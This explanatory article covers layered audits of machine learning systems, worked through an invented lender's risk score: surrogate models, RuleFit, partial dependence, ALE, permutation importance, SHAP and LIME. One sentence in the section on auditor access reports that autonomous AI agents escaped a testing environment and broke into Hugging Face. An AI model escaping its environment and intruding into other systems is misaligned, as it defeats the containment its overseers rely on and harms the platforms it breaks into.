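# Layered auditing of machine learning systems: global model logic, feature attribution and policy checks

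## What a layered audit examines

A layered audit of a machine learning system describes the whole model, explains which inputs drove particular decisions, and checks the model's behaviour against laws or internal rules. Machine learning systems get their rules from data instead of from a programmer, and lenders, hospitals, employers and courts use them to score people. These rules are often too complicated to read directly, so auditors need methods for finding out what a model does before they can judge whether its behaviour is acceptable.

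*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines an audit as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set beforehand. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) also requires that the process be independent and that the auditor communicate the result to stakeholders. Without an agreed criterion, auditors can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) draws this lesson from the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the score's false alarms fell disproportionately on Black defendants. The developer answered that the score met a different standard of fairness, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same risk in every group.

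Cen and Alur sort auditors by who engages them. An internal auditor belongs to the organisation under audit, an external auditor is an independent party that the organisation hires, and a third-party auditor, such as a regulator, journalist or non-profit, is not commissioned by it. Usage varies, and *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) calls all outside auditors external. Developers commission audits to find faults or to support their claims about a product, and some laws require audits, such as New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Banks divide the work further. Under the guidelines that *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed for the Bank for International Settlements, validators who took no part in building a model test whether it is sound, while internal audit mostly assesses whether the bank's arrangements for managing such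 models work.

Internal auditors can see nearly everything, but outsiders rarely learn what they found and tend not to trust it, as Verma and colleagues note. External auditors have more credibility but much less access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for audits of the leading AI companies, recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties and work on standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient one. It also recommends a fixed structure for audit reports, including the scope of the work, the conclusions and the level of assurance, which is the auditor's confidence in those conclusions.

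### A lender's risk score

A small invented model helps to keep the ideas apart. A lender scores applicants for risk on three yes-or-no facts. M is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment, D is 1 if the applicant has high debt, and P is 1 if the applicant lives in district K; otherwise each is 0. The score is

10 + 20M + 10D + 20MD + 10P

and the lender declines anyone who scores 40 or more. The term 20MD adds 20 points only when a missed payment and high debt occur together. All eight combinations are equally common among applicants.

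| Missed payment (M) | High debt (D) | District K (P) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | Accept |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | Accept |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 20 | Accept |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 | Accept |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 30 | Accept |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 40 | Decline |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 60 | Decline |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 70 | Decline |

The auditor does not see the formula. What the auditor can do is submit applicants and read the scores that come back.

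The applicant with a missed payment, low debt and an address in district K scores 40. The lender might write that it would have accepted the application but for the missed payment, which is true because the score would then have been 20. But the lender would also have accepted the same person at an address outside K, with a score of 30, and the letter omits this. Specialists call a statement of how different inputs would have changed the result a counterfactual explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a mortgage that the bank would have approved had the applicant's average debt been 15% lower, and suggest that a layperson may get more from this than from a technical account.

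Such an explanation is for one person and covers one case. A lender could send only accurate letters and still run a model that treats residents of one district worse than everyone else. An auditor checks how the model treats all kinds of applicants against a stated criterion, and reports to someone other than the applicant. Verma and colleagues make a related distinction between explainability, which means making a system's decisions understandable to people, and auditability, which means that a system can be independently assessed whether or not anyone finds it easy to understand.

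### Three layers, three questions

A model's global logic is the way it maps inputs to outputs across all the cases it handles. For the lender, a fair summary would be that missed payments weigh most, that high debt makes them count for more, and that living in district K adds ten points whatever else is true. When a model is complex, the auditor often studies its global logic through a surrogate model, a simple model trained to imitate the complex one's outputs. *UNAD+* (2026), a design for detecting attacks on computer networks, uses a typical surrogate. It fits a single decision tree to the predictions of a random forest, which is a large collection of trees that vote, and analysts then read the dominant rules off the single tree.

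How far to trust the surrogate depends on its fidelity, which is how closely it matches the audited model on a stated set of cases. The result can change with the cases chosen. Suppose somebody summarizes the lender's model as "decline anyone with a missed payment". That rule matches the model for seven of the eight kinds of applicant and fails only for the person who has a missed payment and nothing else. It therefore matches in all four cases within district K, but in only three of the four outside it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes complete fidelity over the entire feature space (every input the model could receive) from empirical fidelity on a finite set of points, with various options in between. An auditor can easily assess complete fidelity when there are only eight possible inputs, but with a realistic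 number, a fidelity figure usually describes a sample, and a reader needs to know which one.

The measure used to compare surrogates also matters, though sometimes less than expected. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), a language model and an analyst each built surrogates for 32 medical risk models. The language model's surrogate was closer for 28 of them by R², which is roughly the share of the variation in a model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. It was closer for 29 by the average gap between the surrogate's predictions and the original model's.

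Feature attribution explains a single output, such as an applicant's score of 40, by giving each input feature a number for how much it contributed. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an example from insurance supervisors in which a customer learns that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. For the applicant with a missed payment and an address in K, the score starts at 10, and the payment adds 20 and the district 10. If the same applicant also has high debt, the score rises to 70, and 20 of those points belong to the missed payment and the debt jointly. An attribution method needs a rule for dividing those 20 points, and the model doesn't determine what that rule should be.

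Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish global explanations, which describe how a model works overall, from local explanations, which describe the inputs behind one output. They observe that developers, validators and regulators mostly want global explanations, while customers want local ones.

To decide whether the lender may add ten points for district K, the auditor needs a policy check, a test with a pass or fail condition derived from a law, a regulation or an internal rule. Many such checks concern protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race or sex on which the law restricts differences in treatment. *FAT Forensics* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and Flach, 2019), which presents a software toolbox for inspecting models, describes a check that changes only the protected features of a person's record to see whether the decision changes. District K is not a protected attribute,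 but if most of its residents belong to one ethnic group, the ten points fall mainly on that group. A test that changed only race would not detect this, because the model does not receive race as an input.

This is also the best argument for using layers. Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with predefined standards, from risk audits, in which auditors ask open-ended questions about how the system works. A policy check alone is only a compliance audit and can catch only the breaches somebody thought to test for. An auditor who has first described the whole model, or traced a few refusals back to their inputs, has seen district K appear in the results and knows to test for it.

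### A common practice without a fixed standard

"Layered audit" describes what many auditors and engineers do and is not the name of a standard. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, January 2024) found no widely adopted norms for AI audits of any kind. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) still listed the lack of clear standards for an effective audit among the field's difficulties.

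Sokol and colleagues put the components of a layered audit into one package in 2019: surrogates of whole models, explanations of single predictions and group fairness measures. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a design for a system that blocks transactions. The design uses SHAP, a widely used attribution method, for traceability and debugging, reserves counterfactual explanations for disputed decisions, and extracts a decision-tree surrogate every week for the compliance files. The tree only describes the model, so using it as a check requires comparing it with a rule that the model could fail.

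Other work uses the word "layers" differently. Mökander and colleagues describe three layers: a governance audit of the company that builds a language model, a model audit before release, and an application audit of each product built on the model. They divide the work by what is examined, whereas a layered audit as described here divides it by the question asked about a model's behaviour. The four-layer "faithfulness audit" in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) is a series of checks on explanations written by a language model, starting with whether the numbers in the text add up.

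### What the auditor can see

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training), its code or its training data. Casper and colleagues use narrower categories, reserving "white-box" for access to the model's own workings, "grey-box" for partial access to those workings, and "outside-the-box" for access to code, data, documentation and deployment details. The level of access tends to depend on who the auditor is. Vadlamani and colleagues list white-box access as typical for a company's own teams, grey-box for trusted third parties, grey or white for regulators, and black-box for outside researchers, civil society and users.

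Auditors do not always get even black-box access. In July 2026, autonomous agents from OpenAI escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only external investigation was carried out by three researchers, who had six days and seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

Researchers disagree about how much access auditors need. Cen and Alur argue for black-box access as the minimum because it doesn't expose trade secrets, works regardless of the model's internals, and produces evidence that clearly comes from the system itself. They concede that it cannot reveal a developer's intentions or show whether the developer followed good practice. Casper and colleagues think black-box access is far from sufficient. They object mainly that there are far too many possible inputs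 to test, so auditors have to guess which ones are relevant, and that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model to pass them without fixing the flaw.

The number of queries needed to recover a model's whole table depends on the number of inputs. Eight are enough for the lender's model, though they don't explain why the district was included in the formula. With thirty yes-or-no features, there would be more than a billion combinations. The form of the output also affects what the auditor can learn. If the lender returned only "accept" or "decline", the same eight queries would not show that one refusal scored 40 and another 70.

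Goyal and colleagues tried to measure the trade-off. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied their access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their size. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. The fairness result comes from 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each, trained on synthetic data, so it may not hold for a large commercial model. Still, the two results suggest that how much access an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit.

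### The model and the deployed system

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, the structure the parameters fit into, and that a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. The EU's AI Act, in *AI Act Documents*, similarly treats models as essential components of AI systems but not as systems on their own. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the OCC, which supervises US national banks, sets out the guidance that US bank regulators issued that April. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and it excludes fixed rules that have no such theory behind them. Under that definition, the lender's instruction to decline at 40 would probably not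 be part of the model.

Applicants face a deployed system, which is the model together with its data feeds, thresholds, business rules and human reviewers. Each of these can change an outcome while the model's formula stays the same. If the lender lowers the threshold from 40 to 30, it declines five of the eight kinds of applicant instead of three. If a data feed wrongly records a missed payment for someone with high debt in district K, that person's score goes from 30 to 70. Staff may also be able to overrule the score. Sun and colleagues point out that under one early definition from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, a program that produces credit scores would count as an AI system only when taken together with the bank employees who approve or refuse the loan.

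Auditors do not always distinguish a model from the system it belongs to. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed 58 documents on audits that go beyond the model to cover how a system's parts fit together. Even in this selected group, they found many that treated a model's accuracy as the performance of the whole system. One audit of "systems" for classifying melanoma measured only the models. They also cite a count of responsible AI measures in which more than 57% targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system.

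In the lender's case, the eight scores describe only the model. They do not measure how accurate the payment records are or how often staff overrule a refusal, and they cannot show whether the model the auditor queried is the one that scores real applicants.

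## Describing the logic of the whole model

An auditor can query the lender's model on every possible input, but most models have too many possible inputs for that, so the auditor usually has to describe the model from a sample of cases. One approach is to fit a surrogate, a simpler model that approximates the audited one, and examine the surrogate instead. Another is to change one input feature at a time and measure how the audited model's output changes.

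### Surrogate models

To build a surrogate, the auditor runs a sample of inputs, usually past or realistic cases, through the audited model and records the outputs. The auditor then fits a small decision tree, or a short list of if-then rules, to predict those outputs. The last step is to check the surrogate's fidelity. For a yes-or-no decision, fidelity is the share of cases where the surrogate and the model agree, ideally measured on cases held back from the fitting. The auditor has to fit the surrogate to the model's outputs, not to what later happened to people. A tree fitted to records of who repaid would be a second credit model, and it could predict repayment very well without describing the lender's model at all.

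The earlier summary, "decline if M", agrees with the lender's model on seven of the eight kinds of applicant, or 87.5%. "Decline if M and D" also agrees on seven, and is wrong only for applicants with a missed payment, low debt and an address in district K. The model's exact rule is "decline if M and (D or P)".

| Rule | Fidelity, all applicants | Fidelity in K | Fidelity outside K | Declined in K | Declined outside K |
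|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline if M | 87.5% | 100% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Decline if M and D | 87.5% | 75% | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Decline if M and (D or P) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 25% |

The two short rules would lead an auditor to different conclusions about debt, which is irrelevant under one and necessary for a refusal under the other. More seriously, both rules give the same refusal rate for district K as for elsewhere, although the lender declines half the applicants from K and a quarter of the others. Nothing in either rule would prompt an auditor to ask about the district.

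Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, define measures for single rules. A rule's coverage is the share of all cases that meet its conditions, and its length is the number of conditions. Its fidelity is the share of covered cases for which the model gives the rule's outcome. "If M, decline" has a length of 1, a coverage of 50% and a fidelity of 75%. "If M and D, decline" and "if M and P, decline" each have a length of 2, a coverage of 25% and a fidelity of 100%. Together, these two rules account for every refusal the lender makes.

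The extra condition raised fidelity but halved coverage. Yuan and colleagues describe this as the usual trade-off, in which more exact rules tend to be longer and cover fewer cases, so the auditor needs more of them. Trees have a similar problem, because a tree may have to be very deep to imitate a complex model, and then it is no easier to read than the model. There are also provable limits on how short a faithful description can be.

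### How average fidelity hides a rare rule

So far, half of all applicants have lived in district K. Suppose instead that only 1% do, and that missed payments and high debt each affect half of applicants everywhere, independently of each other. "Decline if M and D" now differs from the model only for residents of K with a missed payment and low debt. They are 0.25% of applicants, so the rule's fidelity is 99.75%. "Decline if M" differs from the model for the much larger group outside K with a missed payment and low debt, so its fidelity drops to about 75%.

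An auditor who chose a surrogate by average fidelity would pick "decline if M and D" and report a nearly perfect match. But the lender declines residents of K at twice the rate of everyone else. Within K, the surrogate matches the model's decision in only 75% of cases and misses half the refusals.

Methods that keep rule sets short can make this worse. Yuan and colleagues extract candidate rules from a random forest trained on the model's outputs. They then repeatedly add the rule that covers the most new cases, and discard the remaining rules once none would add at least 0.5% of the cases. "If M and P, decline" would add at most 0.25%, so the procedure would discard it. This works for an overview but is a poor way to find a rare rule that the law forbids.

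Auditors should therefore report fidelity separately for each group that a law or policy protects, and for refusals and acceptances, with the number of cases used to calculate each figure. These counts can be very small. A random sample of 1,000 applicants would include about ten from K, of whom two or three would have a missed payment and low debt. To get enough cases, the auditor would have to sample K more heavily or construct test cases. Reporting by subgroup helps only with groups that someone has thought to name.

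A high-fidelity surrogate may also use different inputs from the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that ProPublica overlooked this when it fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to approximate a model that never receives it. Similarly, if most residents of K belonged to one ethnic group, a surrogate given ethnicity in place of address might produce the rule "decline if M and (D or member of that group)". Rudin would call this a summary of predictions and not an explanation. The rule would still be useful evidence of who is refused, but it would misstate how the lender decides.

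### Extracting rules with RuleFit

RuleFit produces a weighted sum of rules instead of a single tree. In *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, Friedman and Popescu (2008) first grow hundreds of small trees through boosting, in which each new tree corrects part of the error left by the earlier ones. They fit each tree to a random subsample and vary the trees' sizes so that some rules are short and others long.

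Every node below the top of a tree then becomes a rule, made up of all the conditions on the path down to it. A tree with six end points yields ten rules, and 500 such trees yield 5,000. Each rule r(x) equals 1 if case x meets all its conditions and 0 if it does not. The final model is

F(x) = a₀ + a₁r₁(x) + a₂r₂(x) + … + a_K r_K(x)

where K is the number of rules. The fitting procedure chooses the weights that minimize the prediction error plus a penalty, λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + … + |a_K|). Known as the lasso, this penalty makes every non-zero weight costly, and the fit typically sets 80% to 90% of them to exactly zero. Friedman and Popescu also add ordinary linear terms, because it takes many rules to approximate a straight line.

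RuleFit was designed to predict real outcomes. On 100 simulated datasets, it was on average slightly more accurate than the tree ensembles it was compared with. In *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre*, Fokkema (2017) tested later software of the same type on four benchmark datasets and found that it was about as accurate as random forests while using fewer variables. An auditor can use RuleFit as a surrogate by fitting it to the audited model's outputs. A later method, RuleSHAP, adapts RuleFit to language models.

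The lender's formula has this form, with M, D, "M and D" and P as the rules and their points as the weights. Friedman and Popescu measure a rule's importance as |a|√(s(1 − s)), where a is the rule's weight and s is its coverage, which they call support. This gives 10 for M, 8.7 for "M and D", and 5 each for D and P. If K held only 1% of applicants, D's importance would fall from 5 to about 1, although the lender would still add ten points to every K resident's score.

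The penalty may remove the district entirely. With these four rules as candidates and all eight kinds of applicant equally common, a moderately heavy penalty leaves only M and "M and D" in the sum. Losing the district would barely reduce fidelity, since a surrogate that reproduced everything else in the lender's formula would have an R² of 93%.

### Partial dependence and accumulated local effects

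Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, consider surrogates useful but usually approximate, and recommend combining them with methods that work on the audited model directly. The best known of these is partial dependence. To find the partial dependence on M, the auditor sets M to 1 in every sampled case, leaves the other features alone, and averages the model's scores. The auditor then does the same with M set to 0. In general,

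PD(x) = (1/N) × the sum of F(x, zᵢ) over all N cases

where x is the value given to the chosen feature and zᵢ stands for the other features of case i.

The lender's average score is 50 with M set to 1 and 20 with M set to 0, an effect of 30 points. The same calculation gives an effect of 20 points for D and 10 for P. The district appears here, although it is absent from both short surrogates.

But a missed payment adds 20 points for someone with low debt and 40 for someone with high debt, so no applicant's score changes by 30. The ICO's *Annexe 3*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, warns that partial dependence can hide such differences by averaging them. It suggests adding individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots, which draw a separate line for each case. Hall and colleagues tried this on a boosted-tree model trained on data with known interactions, where one feature's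 effect depended on another's value. The individual lines diverged from the average over the range where the interactions occurred, and a surrogate tree showed the same interactions there.

The results also depend on whether the auditor averages the lender's scores or its decisions. When the auditor averages decisions, a missed payment raises the refusal rate by 75 percentage points, and high debt and the district raise it by 25 percentage points each. The district is therefore as likely as high debt to push an applicant over the threshold, even though on average it adds only half as many points to the score.

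Partial dependence becomes unreliable when features are correlated, because it averages over combinations that rarely or never occur. Suppose missed payments and high debt always occurred together. Partial dependence would still give 30 points for a missed payment, partly by scoring applicants with a missed payment and low debt, who would not exist. Comparing only real applicants would avoid this, but the difference between those with and without a missed payment would be 50 points, which includes the effect of debt.

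Accumulated local effects, or ALE, avoid both problems by moving in small steps. The method, which Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced, goes as follows:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that hold roughly equal numbers of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, query the model with the feature set to the interval's upper edge and then to its lower edge, leaving the other features unchanged, and take the difference.
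3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the resulting curve so that its mean is zero.

Each case changes only a little, so the queries stay close to the real data. Each difference also compares a case with itself, which largely cancels out the effects of the other features.

Apley tested this on 200 simulated cases with two closely correlated features and a true response of x₁ + x₂². For a regression tree fitted to these data, partial dependence was far too high at low values of x₁, because it used the tree's predictions for combinations of low x₁ and high x₂ that never occurred in the data. The ALE curve was close to the truth. It was also close in all 50 repetitions with neural networks, while partial dependence was often too inaccurate to use. ALE needs only two queries per case, while partial dependence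 needs one for every point on the curve. A 50-point curve therefore takes 25 times as many queries with partial dependence, so ALE is more practical for an auditor with a limited number of queries.

The method is not useful for the lender's yes-or-no features, because their smallest possible step is the whole change from 0 to 1. For numerical features, the auditor has to choose the intervals, and the ICO notes that very narrow ones give unstable estimates while very wide ones lose detail. Apley also cautions against interpreting any single-feature curve on its own when features interact strongly.

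### Permutation importance

Permutation importance ranks features by how much the model's accuracy depends on them. The auditor measures the model's average error on a sample, randomly shuffles one feature's values across the cases, and measures the error again. The increase in error is the feature's importance. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) traces the method to the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001.

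An auditor without repayment records can treat the lender's own outputs as the correct answers. The error then starts at zero, and importance measures how much shuffling a feature changes the output. Shuffling a feature that is split evenly between yes and no changes its value in about half of cases. Each change to the district feature moves the score by 10 points, or 100 when squared, so the average squared change in the score is about 50.

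| Measure | M | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence, score | 30 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| Partial dependence, refusal rate | 75 percentage points | 25 percentage points | 25 percentage points |
| Permutation importance, squared change in score | 500 | 250 | 50 |
| Permutation importance, decisions changed | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The district looks negligible when importance is measured by squared change in score, with a tenth of the importance of a missed payment, but it matters as much as high debt when importance is measured by decisions changed. An audit report that gives only a ranking, without stating the output and error measure used, could support either impression.

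Shuffling also produces impossible cases when features are correlated. Borgonovo and colleagues mention retired children and people who finished school before they were born. The harm depends on the model. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that in an ordinary linear regression, the expected importance depends only on a feature's coefficient and the spread of its values, so correlation does not distort it. The concern is with flexible models, whose predictions for impossible cases can be close to arbitrary. Averaged Shapley values, another common way to rank features across a whole model, can have the same problem.

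One remedy is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features cannot predict. Borgonovo and colleagues propose a version that first transforms each feature to have a bell-shaped distribution, which keeps the shuffled cases within the range of the data. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object that such conditional methods understate the importance of correlated features. If two features carry nearly the same information, each adds little once the other is known, so both look unimportant even if the model relies heavily on them. Zhu and Apley propose a measure based on accumulated local effects (ALE) instead.

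For an audit, Zhu and Apley's objection seems the more important one. A district that could be predicted from income and debt might score close to zero on a conditional measure even if the lender still added ten points for it. The auditor wants to know whether the model uses the district, even if the model could have managed without it.

### Models that are interpretable by design

Rudin thinks that for high-stakes decisions, developers should stop explaining opaque models and build ones that people can read directly. She argues that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, so any surrogate used alongside the original must sometimes be wrong. If a surrogate agrees with the model 90% of the time, the person reading it can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

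Rudin's other main claim is that opaque models are often no more accurate than readable ones, at least for structured data with meaningful features. She reports that three rules using only age and number of past crimes predict reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Readable models can also help developers find mistakes in their data. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved it significantly.

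One modern example is the explainable boosting machine, which *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes as a simple sum of contributions from the features. Many such models also include terms for pairs of features. The lender's formula has this form, with a term for each fact and one for the pair M and D. Anyone allowed to see it would immediately notice the ten points for district K. The rule could still be unacceptable, but the auditor would no longer depend on a surrogate to find it.

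The usual reply is that accuracy or scale can rule such models out. *Transparent AI* (2025) says that simple models do well where the relationships are simple or well understood, but are likely to fall further behind complex ones on data with very many features or subtle patterns. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, offers some support. Its best results came from combining many models of different types, and nobody could read such a combination as a set of rules. However, its main ranking is based on how often one method beats another, not by how much, so a method can rank well above another while being only slightly more accurate.

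Studies that measure the accuracy gap between readable and opaque models tend to find it small on tabular data. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compared an explainable boosting machine with boosted trees, a neural network and foundation models pretrained on many tables. The readable model scored 0.843 and the best alternative 0.844, well within the 0.005 margin the researchers had set beforehand. The readable model also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the most accurate alternative took about 19 minutes. This is one medical task, but *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) covers 55 datasets. It replaced the last stage of a foundation model with one whose weights people can inspect, and average accuracy stayed within 0.12 percentage points of the comparable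 opaque version. The rest of the model remained a neural network, so this is a much weaker kind of transparency than Rudin has in mind.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines and methods that search for a formula performed best at predicting numbers. For yes-or-no classification, which includes most decisions about people, the ranking was not stable. A lender would therefore have to try several methods, and the ones that aim for the sparsest models took much longer to train.

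The label "interpretable" also needs checking. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that the curves and contour plots in supposedly readable additive models are often too irregular to compare with expert knowledge. Koike restricted each pair of features to one simple bell-shaped surface. On six benchmarks, the resulting models were as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as models with unrestricted pairs.

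Opaque models can also help people build readable ones. In *SAFE ML*, Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues (2019) used an opaque model's partial dependence curves to decide where to cut each feature into ranges, then trained a simple model on those ranges. It beat the same kind of simple model trained on the original features in 22 of 24 classification comparisons. The comparisons favored their method, though, because they tuned it on the test data.

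This evidence does not settle the question for images, text or very large models, where Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has major advantages and interpretability is harder to define. But for a credit score based on a table of facts about applicants, the evidence is strong enough that the developer should have to justify using an opaque model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, adding complexity gradually and measuring the gain from each step. An auditor can ask for that comparison, and a lender that never made it has no basis for claiming that it needed an opaque model.

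## Attributing a single decision to its features

Surrogates and effect curves describe a model across many cases, but when an applicant disputes a refusal, the auditor has to explain one output. Feature attribution methods do this by dividing the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score, such as the average, among the input features.

Two of the lender's refused applicants have a missed payment and live in district K. One has high debt and scores 70, while the other has low debt and scores 40. All eight kinds of applicant are again equally common, so the three features are independent and the average score is 35.

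### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply it to a model, the auditor starts with the average score and reveals the applicant's features one at a time. After each one, the auditor recalculates the average score, keeping the revealed features fixed and filling in the others from the general population, then attributes the change in score to the feature just revealed.

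For the applicant who scores 70, revealing the missed payment first raises the average score from 35 to 50. Revealing it after the high debt raises the average from 45 to 65. The second increase is larger because the two features together trigger the extra 20 points. A feature's Shapley value is the change in average score from revealing it, averaged over all possible orders of revealing the features.

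| Order | Missed payment (M) | High debt (D) | District K (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, D, P | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| M, P, D | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| D, M, P | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| D, P, M | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| P, M, D | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| P, D, M | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 17.5 | 12.5 | 5 |

The three averages add up to 35, the gap between 70 and the average score. For the applicant who scores 40, the same procedure gives 12.5 for the missed payment, −12.5 for debt and 5 for the district. The contribution from debt is negative because this applicant's debt is low.

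In general, for a model with n features,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, the sum runs over every set S of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the average output when the auditor has revealed only S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this formula. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: the attributions add up to the output, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. The theorem assumes v is already defined, but an auditor can define it in several ways,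 and most of the choices discussed below are choices of v.

Auditors often average the absolute attributions over many cases to rank the features of a whole model. Over the lender's eight cases, the averages are 15 for the missed payment, 10 for debt and 5 for the district. If only 1% of applicants lived in K, the district's average would drop to about 0.2, and the ranking would hide the district's effect, as the short surrogates did. But the district's attribution for a resident of K would still be 9.9 points. Explaining individual cases can therefore uncover a rare rule if the auditor picks a case it applies to.

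### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The exact calculation needs v for every subset of the features. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so practical methods need a shortcut.

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, needs only black-box access. The auditor draws a sample of subsets. For each one, the auditor keeps the applicant's values for the features in the subset, fills in the rest from a set of background cases, and averages the model's outputs. The auditor then fits a linear model to these averages, with a 0-or-1 variable for whether each feature was kept. A subset that keeps s of the n features gets the weight

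(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The fit must also reproduce the average score when no feature is kept and the applicant's score when all are. With ten features, a subset of one gets 70 times the weight of a subset of five. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression over all the subsets gives exactly the Shapley values. A regression over a sample of subsets gives an estimate.

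In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) used up to 1,024 subsets and 100 background cases, which can require more than 100,000 predictions to explain the decision about one applicant. Explaining 9,000 cases from a consumer credit dataset took them about 24 hours on one graphics processor.

TreeSHAP is much faster but works only on decision trees and sums of trees, and the auditor needs access to the trees themselves. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes how the algorithm sends all the subsets of features down a tree together and tracks the proportion that reaches each end point. At each split, the subsets that include the feature being split on follow the applicant's branch, and the rest divide between both branches in proportion to the training cases that went each way. The Shapley values for a sum of trees are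 the sums of the values for each tree, so the algorithm can treat each tree separately.

TreeSHAP's running time grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L the number of end points per tree and D the depth. For 500 trees with six end points and a depth of three, that product is 27,000, regardless of how many features the model has. TreeSHAP does not sample subsets at random, so repeating it on the same trees gives the same result.

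### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, explains a single decision by fitting a simple surrogate model that only has to be accurate near that case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced it as a way to explain any classifier. The auditor creates variations of the applicant's record, queries the original model on each, gives more weight to variations closer to the original record, and fits a linear model to the weighted results. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

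*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives the usual weight as exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance from the original case and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The auditor has to choose σ, which can matter a great deal. Suppose the auditor queries all eight combinations of the lender's features and defines d² as the number of features changed.

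| Applicant | Weighting | M | D | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 70 | All variations equal | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Score 70 | Almost only the nearest | about 40 | about 30 | 10 |
| Score 40 | All variations equal | 30 | −20 | 10 |
| Score 40 | Almost only the nearest | about 20 | about −30 | 10 |

The most important feature for the applicant who scores 40 is the missed payment under one weighting and low debt under the other, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

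LIME attributes 10 points to the district and SHAP attributes 5. Both figures are correct. LIME's coefficient compares living in K with living elsewhere, whereas the Shapley value compares this applicant with an average over applicants, half of whom also live in K.

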